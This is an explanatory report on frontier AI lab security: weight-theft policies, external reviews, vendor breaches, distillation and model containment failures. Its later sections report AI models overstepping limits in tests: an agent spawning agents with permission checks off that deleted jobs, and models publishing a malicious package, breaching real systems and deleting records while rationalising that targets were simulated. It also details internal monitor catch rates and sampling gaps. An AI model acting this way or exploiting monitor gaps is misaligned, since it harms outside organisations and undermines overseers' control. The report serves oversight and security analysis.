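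Anthropic has since strengthened outside review somewhat. Version 3.2 of its policy let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, require Anthropic to arrange external reviews of its risk reports. Otherwise, a review is mandatory only if a report covers a model past the research threshold and the public version omits so much that readers cannot judge its conclusions. Anthropic can still release a model if a reviewer disagrees. The company wants third parties to eventually decide whether developers' arguments are good enough.

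The collective-action argument is weaker for security than for a pause in development, because a lab can improve its security while it continues to train models, and doing so protects its models from theft by less careful actors. The argument still partly applies, because the controls at SL4 and above restrict how researchers work, and a lab that adopts them alone may fall behind. But Anthropic could commit to reaching a security level by a certain date without committing to pause development if its competitors don't. The roadmap published with version 3.0 came closest to such a commitment. According to thezvi, it set a goal of improving security across the board by July 2027, although Anthropic thought automated research might arrive as early as the start of that year.

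### Google DeepMind's levels

Google DeepMind ties its thresholds to RAND's scale. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended security in line with SL2 for a model that gives enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause severe additional harm. It recommended SL3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI development, and SL4 for one that could fully automate the work of any team at Google focused on improving AI.

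In February 2025 the company had said it wanted especially high security for models that can automate AI development because, if they spread without control, society may be unable to manage or adapt to the pace of change. This suggests why it placed cyber lower on the scale. A stolen hacking model can do great damage, but a stolen research model could also help the thief build better models, including ones better at hacking.

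The recommendation of SL2 for cyber is clear, but SL2 does not cover criminal syndicates or insiders, and both would have good reason to want a model that can carry out severe cyberattacks. Such a low level makes more sense if thieves could soon get the same skill from an open-weight model, though stealing the model would still give them that skill several months earlier.

### What European and Californian rules require

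The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Each developer that signs must set a security goal naming the attackers its defences should stop. The goal must cover insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and any other attackers the developer expects, and it must reflect the current and expected capabilities of the developer's models. The Code therefore ties the choice of attackers to the models' capabilities, as a good threshold should, but lets the developer decide how strong to assume those attackers are.

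California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfer by people inside or outside the company. The law sets no minimum level of security, but a developer that doesn't follow its framework faces penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that promises more security therefore takes on more legal risk.

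The leading labs have responded by writing separate documents for regulators. Anthropic addresses SB 53 outside its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both Californian and European rules, but OpenAI (2026) still treats the Preparedness Framework as the basis for managing the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

The governance framework covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It has three tiers of cyber skill, and the highest repeats the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical. Its security measures include encrypted weights, approval by several people for access, rate limits on the interfaces to the weights, staff screening, and sandboxes that restrict outgoing connections by default. OpenAI does not vary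 these measures by tier, so this document doesn't tie security to cyber skill either. It has a section on insiders but does not grade outside attackers.

### The attackers each text covers

| Text | Cyber skill that triggers stronger security | Attackers the security should stop |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automating attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or finding and exploiting important flaws | Outsiders and insiders of unspecified strength |
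| OpenAI, Critical | Finding and exploiting zero-days in many hardened systems, or carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets | Not specified in the 2025 framework |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | No formal threshold | For ASL-3, criminals, corporate spies and ordinary employees, but not sophisticated or state-compromised insiders |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | None | For automated research, users backed by top-tier states and insiders up to the chief executive, as a recommendation to the industry |
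| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Substantial help with high-impact cyberattacks | Professionals looking for easy targets (SL2) |
| EU Code of Practice | Current and expected capabilities, with no fixed threshold | Non-state outsiders, insiders and others the developer expects |
| SB 53 | None | People inside and outside the company, of unspecified strength |

Suppose a lab finishes a model that can take over hardened company networks but is no better than its predecessor at biology or AI research. OpenAI's policy would require the lab to halt development until it had set a standard for protecting the model. Google DeepMind's 2025 recommendations would call for SL2 security. Anthropic's policy would require no protections beyond those already in place.

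None of these policies explicitly makes a model's hacking skill a reason to require protection against theft by a leading state. Google DeepMind and Anthropic recommend SL4 only for other capabilities. A lab that signed the EU Code would have to include such a state in its security goal if it expected one to attack, but the lab itself judges whether to expect that.

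## What reviews have found about labs' actual security

Outsiders have had few chances to check whether labs have put in place the security their policies describe. Most of the evidence comes from the labs themselves, and much of the rest from people who could see only part of a lab's systems. The most direct rating so far appeared in the *Financial Times* on 4 December 2026.

### The Financial Times report

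The Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, attributes the rating to two unnamed people familiar with the matter and adds that Reuters could not independently verify the report. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026), the rating applies to the labs, not to particular models. A company-wide rating would not show whether a lab guards its newest model more closely than the others, as OpenAI began to do with Astra in August.

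The difference between "at" and "just below" SL3 matters because a rating below SL3 gives no reason to assume that a lab can keep out most criminal syndicates, though a lab that misses the level by a few measures may still do so. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, uses the looser phrase "at or below Level 3" and suggests that the labs' current safeguards may work against cybercriminals.

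Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the White House National Security Council and has examined how the two labs protect themselves, was more critical, telling the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". That level is well below what a lab needs to defend against a state like China. Rosen thinks better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and letting fewer employees see sensitive information. Mehta notes that these steps could slow the development of new models. Rosen also wants the US government to share classified threat assessments and specialist expertise with the labs.

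Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, saw a mismatch between what the labs say about risk and what they spend on security. She said the labs could do much more and "should frankly be required to". Outsiders can't easily check her assessment because the labs publish few figures on security spending. As an exception, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reported that 5.2% of the company's employees were in security and related roles in May 2025, near the bottom of the 5 to 10% range anticipated by Anthropic's own standard. That figure doesn't measure how well those employees were doing their work.

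The rating also gives a rough check on Dean's 2025 forecast that security for a leading US lab's weights would be at 3.3 by December 2026. If the reviewers graded as Dean would have, the two labs are slightly behind that forecast.

### What a reviewer can learn without access

Faisal reports that Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the reviews, saying that RAND had conducted them without access to Anthropic's internal systems. *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), from the Israeli news site ynet, describes the assessments as carried out at the two companies, which could suggest that the reviewers had inside access. Anthropic's statement is more specific and is the better guide to how its own review was done.

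A reviewer without access can read a lab's policies, interview former employees, trace its suppliers and check which of its machines answer requests from the internet. But the reviewer can't see whether the second employee who approves access to the weights reads each request before approving it, or count the exceptions to the lab's controls. When Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 controls, it listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among the work still to do. An outsider's rating would be too high if they knew about the controls but not the exceptions, or too low if they didn't know about a secret control. Anthropic's objection therefore makes the rating less certain, but it doesn't show that the true level is higher.

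Outsiders can show that a lab's security falls short more reliably than they can show that it is adequate. In the summer of 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of a Claude model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). The break-in was part of a bug-hunting programme, according to Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026). The researchers proved there was a way in without being shown OpenAI's network, but this doesn't establish that they could have reached the model weights.

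A lab's published promises can also limit the security level it claims to meet. ASL-3 does not promise protection against insiders who can reach the systems that process the weights, so Anthropic does not claim to meet all of SL3, regardless of what a reviewer might find. Its actual security may be better than it promises, since requiring a second person's approval hinders these insiders. Anthropic and the reviewers agree about attackers working for a state, but they disagree about how close the company is to SL3.

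The Washington Times (2024) reported that Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, had interviewed insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other labs, and had concluded that some of the top labs were badly protected against espionage. Interviews can reveal problems that an outside inspection misses, because employees know which rules their colleagues ignore. But employees may also have grievances, and each sees only part of the company. These interviews took place before Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 controls, so they are better evidence of the labs' security at the time than of their security now.

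### Anthropic's account of its own defences

Anthropic's risk reports include an appendix on weight security. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) listed ten notable controls, which are easiest to understand as obstacles to a particular thief.

A thief who tricks an engineer into typing a password into a fake login page still can't log in, because logging in also requires a physical key that works only with the genuine site. If the thief instead steals a token from an open session, sensitive systems reject commands sent from outside approved network locations, and privileged cloud accounts require a new login every hour. The thief could try to work from the engineer's laptop, but it runs only software that Anthropic has approved. Even then, a second employee has to approve any access to the weights. The thief would still have to move several terabytes through a network that limits outgoing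 data and raises an alarm at unusual traffic.

That is a respectable set of defences against criminals. It falls short of what RAND asks for against states:

| Part of the defence | Anthropic's ten published controls | RAND's SL4 benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Restrictions in the network | Specialised hardware |
| Weights while a model is running | No specific control | Encryption except inside a protected part of the processor |
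| Independent layers of defence | Several, number not given | Four |
| Attackers with new zero-days | Out of scope | The main attackers to stop |

Anthropic may have other, secret controls, so we can't tell from the table which level it has reached. But the published controls fit a rating near SL3 much better than one near SL4. In February, Anthropic wrote that stopping sophisticated insiders and states with novel zero-day attacks would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

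The August 2026 report kept that scope. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) finds that Anthropic again listed ten controls but blacked out its caveats on six, without indicating which six. In February, Anthropic had marked a redaction on only one, the rule about a second person's approval. The controls may have acquired more exceptions, or Anthropic may have looked harder for exceptions and written them down. The public version doesn't show which, and the difference matters a good deal for the rating.

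Anthropic also wrote in August that no frontier developer, itself included, yet meets the higher standard of stopping sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers. According to Faisal, it said it was investing heavily to get there. Anthropic's statement about itself is strong evidence, because a company gains little by admitting that a foreign government could probably steal from it. Its claim about competitors is weaker evidence, because Anthropic does not run their networks and its own shortfall looks better if everyone shares it.

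In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) points out that by August Anthropic had an unreleased model, "Model 2", that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, but was still applying only ASL-3 precautions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an external review of the August report but had not, and thezvi thinks it should next time.

### Whether ASL-3 covered the cloud companies' staff

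Anthropic's models run largely on other companies' machines. The essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that this put Anthropic in breach of its own policy. The ASL-3 security standard required the company to be "highly protected" against most attackers, including corporate espionage teams. Staff at a cloud company can reach the machines that hold the weights, and some of Anthropic's hosts, such as Google, also build competing models. By the essay's reasoning, Anthropic was not meeting the standard if it couldn't stop an espionage team at one of its hosts.

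The wording of the standard makes this hard to decide. It covers "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process weights, and excludes "sophisticated" insiders, who have such access or can request it. A technician who repairs servers in a cloud company's data centre can open the machine but has no permission to read the files on it. The technician is a basic insider if only permission counts as access, but a sophisticated one if physical access also counts, in which case Anthropic had not promised to protect against them. The standard also lists espionage teams among the attackers to stop, and the technician could be working for one.

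An Anthropic employee replied publicly that, as far as they could tell, the company was highly protected against the attackers in scope. The employee counted partner companies' staff among those attackers if they had physical access to machines but no authorised access to weights. This reading is less convenient for Anthropic, because excluding those staff would have ended the argument. The employee also stressed that leaving an attacker out of scope did not mean Anthropic would consider a theft by that attacker unimportant. But the employee was giving a personal impression, had not made the decision, and did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls.

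According to Anthropic's 2025 report on ASL-3, its cloud partners needed controls equivalent to Anthropic's own, including multi-factor authentication, separation from other customers' systems, protections against insiders, audit logs, penetration tests and approval for access to deployed models. Most of these controls govern what people do through the cloud company's normal systems. They are less useful against someone who controls the machine itself and can read its memory, which is why RAND's SL4 calls for processors that block the host's access to that memory. Someone stealing a large model this way would still have to collect its pieces without alerting a colleague or setting off an alarm.

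The essay identified a real weakness but did not prove a breach, because nobody has published an inspection of the partners' data centres. The reply didn't supply that evidence either. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the detailed list of ASL-3 requirements as "overly rigid" and kept the general aims. That change did not alter the technicians' access, but it may leave the dispute unresolved.

### Tests of monitoring and sandboxes

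Anthropic has let at least one outsider test one of its defences from the inside. In February and March 2026, a staff member of METR, the evaluation non-profit, spent three weeks trying to get past the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. The tester found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic had fixed some of them by the time of its August report, according to rud.is. Anthropic also acknowledged that there were simple ways to turn the monitoring off, but described them only in the report's unredacted version.

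The monitor itself did well in earlier tests. Anthropic reported in February that the monitor caught 91% of 187 invented cases of subtle attacks, 98% of 46 cases from one outside group, and all 37 simple cases from AISI. An older Claude model had generated the AISI cases, so that result is weak evidence that the monitor would catch an agent as skilled as Mythos. The monitor also caught all five real transcripts that staff had edited to include harmful actions, but the editors had not tried repeatedly to fool it.

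In August, Anthropic's monitor checked a quarter of the most consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which a model used tools. If it picked requests independently at the 0.2% rate, it would have an 18% chance of checking at least one of an agent's requests if the agent made 100, and an 86% chance if it made 1,000. One checked request may be enough, because the monitor also reads what led up to it. But a short theft or act of sabotage in this traffic would probably have gone unexamined. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had since extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier models by agents.

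In one accident at Anthropic, an employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off. One of these deleted many other jobs running on the cluster, and staff noticed only because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. The company has since added controls that it thinks would very likely have prevented the accident. An outside reviewer would have seen that the lab had monitoring and permission checks, but could not have known that neither applied here.

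The results for Anthropic's sandboxes are more encouraging. After the incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic used automated monitors to search transcripts of its recent internal evaluations for escapes. In evaluations run inside its own sandbox tools, the search found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach outside resources. It did find several sandboxes that staff had misconfigured, and models had exploited the mistakes without compromising anything outside. Anthropic has also had its models probe the sandboxes for weaknesses since it developed Mythos Preview, and it has moved its riskiest cyber tests to stronger isolation.

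I'd expect a search of this kind to catch a crude escape more reliably than a subtle one.

It relies on monitors recognising an escape when they read about one. It also covers evaluations run on Anthropic's own tools, whereas the incidents Anthropic reported in July happened in an outside evaluator's environment.

Anthropic's wider security drive, which began in April, has also produced results that only the company can check. It cut the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, made internal services verify each other's identity, and retired old shared infrastructure. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to normal work, and Anthropic says most had done so by early summer. The August report, which covers events up to mid-July, still put sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers out of scope.

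### What the other labs have disclosed

OpenAI has described many of its security controls but not the class of attacker they are meant to stop, so its statements can't be compared with the newspaper's rating as Anthropic's appendix can.

The *Financial Times* rating did not cover Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, and no comparable rating of them on RAND's scale appears to be public. Google DeepMind's framework recommends RAND levels for future models, but that does not show what protects its current one. thezvi recalls Elon Musk saying that xAI had no safety department because everyone there was responsible for safety, but that remark is about safety in general and does not show how well xAI guards its weights.

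attacksurfaceai, in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts frontier AI companies as a group at roughly SL3. If that is right, OpenAI and Anthropic are typical. But a single grade for the whole industry is hard to test when most of its members have published so little, and a lab's silence is compatible with either strong or weak security.

A lab can also benefit from staying silent. Reports on the newspaper's findings quoted Anthropic's August admission against it, while OpenAI avoided the comparison because it had no such admission on record. If admissions like this mainly bring bad press, other labs have a reason not to make them unless required to.

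### The auditors due by the end of December

Outside auditors may soon see more than RAND did. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Both deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump in September.

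The accord is voluntary, so it falls short of the requirement Neuberger called for. Companies also have to choose their auditors a month before the standards are due, so a lab could hire a firm that is good at checking paperwork and then find that the standards require people who can break into a network.

An auditor with access to internal systems could answer Anthropic's objection to the RAND reviews. The auditor would need to see both the security controls and the exceptions to them, and to attack the defences with a model as capable as the lab's best. The standards could also specify which attackers a lab must be able to stop, which most of the labs' own documents leave vague. Many of the weights sit in other companies' data centres, so an audit of only the lab's own offices and accounts would miss the machines a thief most wants to reach.

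## When outsiders reached labs' systems or models

Break-ins test a lab's security more directly than reviewers' estimates of which attackers it could stop, but the public hears about only some of them. In the known cases, outsiders have read a lab's internal messages, used a model reserved for selected companies, and searched for a model that nobody outside the lab was meant to have. None of these cases involved stolen model weights.

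### OpenAI's internal messages

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its AI from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. The public did not learn of the breach until July 2024, when the New York Times reported it, citing two unnamed people. The Star also ran the article, as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

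OpenAI's executives told the board about the hack and told staff at a meeting in April 2023, according to NDTV. They did not tell the public because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and they did not inform the FBI. They may have been right about who the hacker was, but someone working for a government would try to look like a private individual, and nobody outside the company checked at the time.

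Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety at OpenAI, then wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later said it disagreed with many of his claims about its work. By mid-2024, the company had a Safety and Security Committee that included Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, though its task was to consider the risks of future technology.

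Such a theft seemed less dangerous then. In June 2024, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told the newspaper that the company's latest technology would probably not do great harm to society if someone else had it. Less than two years later, Anthropic was restricting access to Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking skill.

### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it offered the model to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so they could strengthen their security before a wider release. A handful of people in a private online forum started using it the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). The Next Web reported that the forum was a chat channel for gathering information about unreleased AI models, and that the group proved its access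 with screenshots and a live demonstration.

A group of users gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group combined that person's access with information that other hackers had taken from Mercor, a training-data company (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, 2026). Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected (Hackread, *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach*, 2026).

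The group used one of the world's most capable hacking models for simple tasks such as making websites. Tom's Hardware reports that it did so to avoid Anthropic's attention. No known attack resulted from the access, but the tactic shows that a filter for harmful requests won't catch unauthorised users who avoid making them.

David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. He also inferred that if a random online forum could get in, China already had. His first point is persuasive, but the second goes further than the evidence. The forum's success suggests only that a capable intelligence agency could have used the model.

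The month before, a misconfigured publishing system had also revealed the existence of Anthropic's Mythos Preview early. The company later released the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent, by mistake that same month. attacksurfaceai cites these lapses and the April access as signs of low baseline security. The accidents are weak evidence about the protection of model weights, which relies on other controls, but they show that mistakes could get past Anthropic's checks on what it made public.

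### One incident or two

In its August risk report, Anthropic disclosed that contractors at companies that label training data had obtained an API key, a code that lets its holder send requests to a lab's models. The contractors used models their work did not require, including Mythos Preview. The Next Web and rud.is describe this incident without connecting it to the forum group, but it has much in common with the account of that group.

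| | The forum group | The contractors in the August report |
|---|---|---|
| People | A handful of users, one of them a contractor's employee | A few contractors at data-labelling vendors |
| General cause | A contractor's access and information from the Mercor breach | A flaw in a data-collection platform |
| Where it happened | A vendor's environment | A vendor's environment |
| Time with Mythos Preview | From the announcement to about two weeks later, when the story appeared | About two weeks |
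| How it came to light | A person told Bloomberg | An outside tip in April |
| How it ended | The group still had access when Bloomberg reported | Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of learning of it |

The accounts give different causes, but both could be true if the contractor's employee used the flaw and the Mercor information helped the group find the model. The accounts of how the access ended are harder to reconcile. If Bloomberg's questions were the outside tip, Anthropic would presumably have cut off access around the time the story appeared, but the story said the group still had access. Bloomberg's source may have been describing the situation as it was a few hours earlier.

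They are probably the same event, though Anthropic has not confirmed this in the published accounts. If they were separate, two groups would have reached the same restricted model through vendors in the same month, which would be worse for Anthropic.

According to the August disclosure, the key worked for several weeks in total and gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic cut off this access the day it learned of it and reviewed the logs. It said that nobody had taken weights, seen customer data or breached its core networks. thezvi agrees that the contractors are unlikely to have worked on biological weapons, but worries more that somebody used the access to train a copy of the model.

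Anthropic could end this access because the contractors never had the weights. But Anthropic responded only after an outsider told it about the access, so the incident is better evidence of a quick reaction than of good detection.

### A criminal's search for an unreleased Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its September threat report, describes a more determined attempt by a Russian-speaking criminal it calls GTG-50020. The criminal had previously broken into hotel-booking and financial technology companies, and in one case took about 26 gigabytes of data and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it.

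The criminal then began attacking AI companies. The first known victim was an AI vendor with an automated test environment that held its API keys for several labs' models. The criminal took over the environment, stole the keys and immediately used them for further attacks at the vendor's expense. A second campaign from the same infrastructure hit roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, reusing an attack that had already worked with small changes for each target.

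A criminal tried more than a dozen ways to access a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and all of them failed. Anthropic says that every stolen key belonged to a customer and came from that customer's systems, and that the criminal never compromised Anthropic's own systems.

This case bears directly on the gap between attackers' skill and labs' security because the criminal used AI in the attacks. Groups of agents searched for weaknesses in parallel and tested whether the access they found worked. In Anthropic's case studies of hacking, the attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, so the criminal apparently used released Claude models to look for a better one. Attacking seven or eight companies a day would once have taken a sizeable team.

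Anthropic's defences held against this attacker, which fits the rating at or just below SL3. But the attacker spread its campaign across thirty companies in four days, so the result doesn't show whether the defences would hold against a patient operation focused on one company. Anthropic is also the only source for the claim that the attack on it failed.

### Copying skill through a model's answers

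Outsiders can get some of a model's skill without breaking into its developer's systems. In distillation, a developer sends a model huge numbers of requests and trains another model on the answers. The NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, warned in September 2026 that six companies based in China had done this on an industrial scale. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok among the models the companies used.

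The companies did not obtain the weights. A distilled model is usually less capable than the original, but it can still acquire dangerous skills without the original's safeguards. According to rud.is, Anthropic considers a distillation attack successful if it collects about 10,000 or more transcripts and they make another model clearly better at coding, hacking or biology. Anthropic also says in the threat report that only one of the misuse cases it describes, an illicit distillation case, involved its strongest model family, Fable and Mythos.

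Locking down storage doesn't stop outsiders from training their own models on a lab's model's answers, because the lab sells those answers. Anthropic defends against this by showing users summaries of a model's reasoning instead of the full text. When it trained other models on these protected transcripts, they gained clearly less skill at coding and hacking, though results for biology were mixed. As of mid-July, the newest of these defences covered only Fable 5, and Anthropic described them as not yet highly robust against deliberate attempts to bypass them.

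### Vendors as the way in

Except in the 2023 intrusion, the attackers in these cases got as far as they did by going through other companies. For example, the LiteLLM malware of March 2026 led to the breach at Mercor, and a few weeks later information stolen from Mercor helped the forum group find Mythos Preview. A flaw in software that another company had installed had apparently exposed Anthropic.

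Vendors are hard to secure because so many people work through them. About 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's models through its human-feedback platforms, where contractors rate and write conversations. The vendors, not Anthropic, vetted them. Anthropic admitted, The Next Web reports, that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors. Anthropic had not considered the platforms as a source of risk in its February risk report.

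Breaking into one vendor can also give an attacker access to many of its customers. The September threat report describes how suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters breached a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also collected login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. None of the named victims is a frontier lab, but labs also buy software from outside companies.

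Stolen keys help attackers hide as well as save money, because their activity appears to come from the paying customer who owns the key. One ShinyHunters affiliate used a stolen key for about three weeks. A French-speaking activist who attacked political parties and media ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys.

Attackers may have gone through vendors so often because labs guard their core systems well enough to make vendors the easier route. Or they may have wanted only to use a model, for which a vendor's key is enough. Stealing the weights requires reaching machines that hold them, and the vendor cases provide little evidence of how well those machines would withstand an attack.

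### What a lack of known theft shows

At the end of 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, and none of the 2026 cases was one. The more likely a theft is to become public, the more reassuring this record is.

Hearing no reports that a frontier model's weights were stolen is much stronger evidence against theft by criminals, who tend to sell or publish what they steal, than against theft by an intelligence agency. Some invented figures illustrate the difference. If you initially thought there was a 30% chance that criminals had stolen the weights, and an 80% chance that the public would have heard about such a theft, hearing nothing should lower your estimate to about 8%. If you started with the same 30% for an intelligence agency, but only a 20% chance that the public would have heard, hearing nothing should lower your estimate only to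 about 26%.

The labs' record of noticing problems gives little reason to assume that they would detect a careful thief. Anthropic learned of the contractors' access from an outsider. It also missed three intrusions by its own models until it reviewed 141,006 test runs, a figure given in a letter from Rep. Casar's office (2026). Those intrusions should have been easier to catch than a spy's, because a model under test is less careful and its actions are recorded. Weight theft should be easier to notice in one respect, because the thief has to move a lot of data.

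Disclosure is uneven too, so counting known incidents cannot show which lab is safest. The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI stayed private for more than a year, until two people spoke about it anonymously. Bloomberg's source for the Mythos story asked not to be named for fear of reprisal. Anthropic appears in most of the 2026 cases partly because it publishes long accounts of its own failures. thezvi credits the company with revealing much that it did not have to, but finds this reassuring only if it isn't leaving out the worst.

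An optimist can argue that layered defences have worked as intended, since outsiders repeatedly got close to a lab without obtaining the weights. The 2023 hacker reached messages but not the systems that held the models. The contractors could use Mythos Preview but not copy it, and a criminal with AI agents failed in more than a dozen attempts.

A pessimist would reply that none of these people was the kind of attacker the labs most need to worry about. The forum group showed a journalist that it had access, and the criminal reused one method on thirty targets. OpenAI believed the 2023 hacker was a lone individual. Attackers like these are also the most likely to be caught, so the public record would look much the same even if an intelligence agency had gained access undetected.

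The optimist's case is convincing for amateurs and ordinary criminals, at least at Anthropic. For states, the pessimist's objection is decisive, because no leading intelligence agency is known to have tested a lab's weight storage. Distillation is slight evidence for the optimist. Six Chinese companies probably would not have worked so hard to collect a model's answers if they already had its weights, though an agency could hold stolen weights without sharing them with companies.

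That evidence may also become less reassuring as distillation gets harder. Anthropic expects tighter customer checks and better defences against distillation to make stealing weights more attractive by comparison, according to rud.is. Developers who now train on a model's outputs would then have more reason to try to steal its weights.

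## When models under test reached real systems

AI models also got into other organisations' systems in 2026 without any outsider directing them. In the best-documented cases, a model being tested with some of its safeguards off acted on systems nobody had allowed it to use, which is a containment failure.

Containment can fail in three ways. In an open-door failure, the model uses a connection to the outside that someone left open by mistake. In a misused-access failure, the testers connect the model to the internet on purpose, and it does something there that they did not intend. In a broken-barrier failure, the model exploits a flaw to get past a control meant to stop it.

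Checking the settings before a test can prevent a model from reaching real systems through a connection left open by mistake. Misuse of access the model was given calls for tighter limits on the connection and live monitoring of what the model does with it. An incident directly tests a model's skill against a lab's infrastructure only when the model breaks through a security barrier.

| | Anthropic's tests | AISI's test | OpenAI's test |
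|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of failure | Open door | Misused access | Broken barrier |
| Who ran it | Anthropic, in an outside partner's environment | AISI | OpenAI |
| Safeguards off | Cyber safeguards | The developers' cyber filters | Cyber filters, standard instructions and automatic review of actions |
| Outside systems reached | Several organisations' systems, including a security vendor's database | Public online services, including GitHub | Four services, including Hugging Face |
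| Who noticed | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search | AISI's general security monitoring | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Public disclosure | Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure for three incidents, at least seven months after the event for a fourth | Seven days after detection | Two days after OpenAI detected it |

### An open connection in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July 2026 and added a fourth, from January, in a later assessment. In each case, a Claude model had to retrieve hidden information from a practice server, in a test built by the same outside partner. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

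In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a real security vendor's database. In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts but stopped when it worked out that they were real. In the January incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

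Anthropic began looking for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed its own incident on 21 July. It searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents within nine days, but the search had missed some transcripts. In August, staff collecting records for METR found the missed transcripts, which contained the January incident. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million for a Claude model to review, and the model found no other case as serious.

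Six of the seven runs were among the original 141,000, a rate of about one in 23,500. Many of the other runs may never have had an open connection, so the rate among those that did was probably higher. Testers repeat these exercises many thousands of times, so a lab should expect even a rare failure to happen eventually.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour, because the models had regularly described the internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. It now thinks instead that the models tended to interpret the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that they were willing to risk harm to finish the task. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when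 the transcript included clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model may have stopped by luck, since it continued in most reruns.

A closed connection would have prevented all four incidents, as Anthropic also believes. But the reruns suggest that testers can't rely on a model to stop when the connection is open.

### Whether Anthropic's own security contributed

Anthropic says its internal security did not contribute to the July 30 incidents. The connection was already open in someone else's environment, so the models did not need to hack their way out. The claim is right in the narrow sense that the models did not get past any of Anthropic's own defences, and the incidents provide almost no evidence about how well the company protects its weights.

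In the same post, however, Anthropic calls the incidents a failure of operational security and admits that it relied on a single layer of defence. Its hardening work since April had overlooked evaluations, especially those in third parties' environments. It watched some high-risk tests live but generally had automated tools review only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

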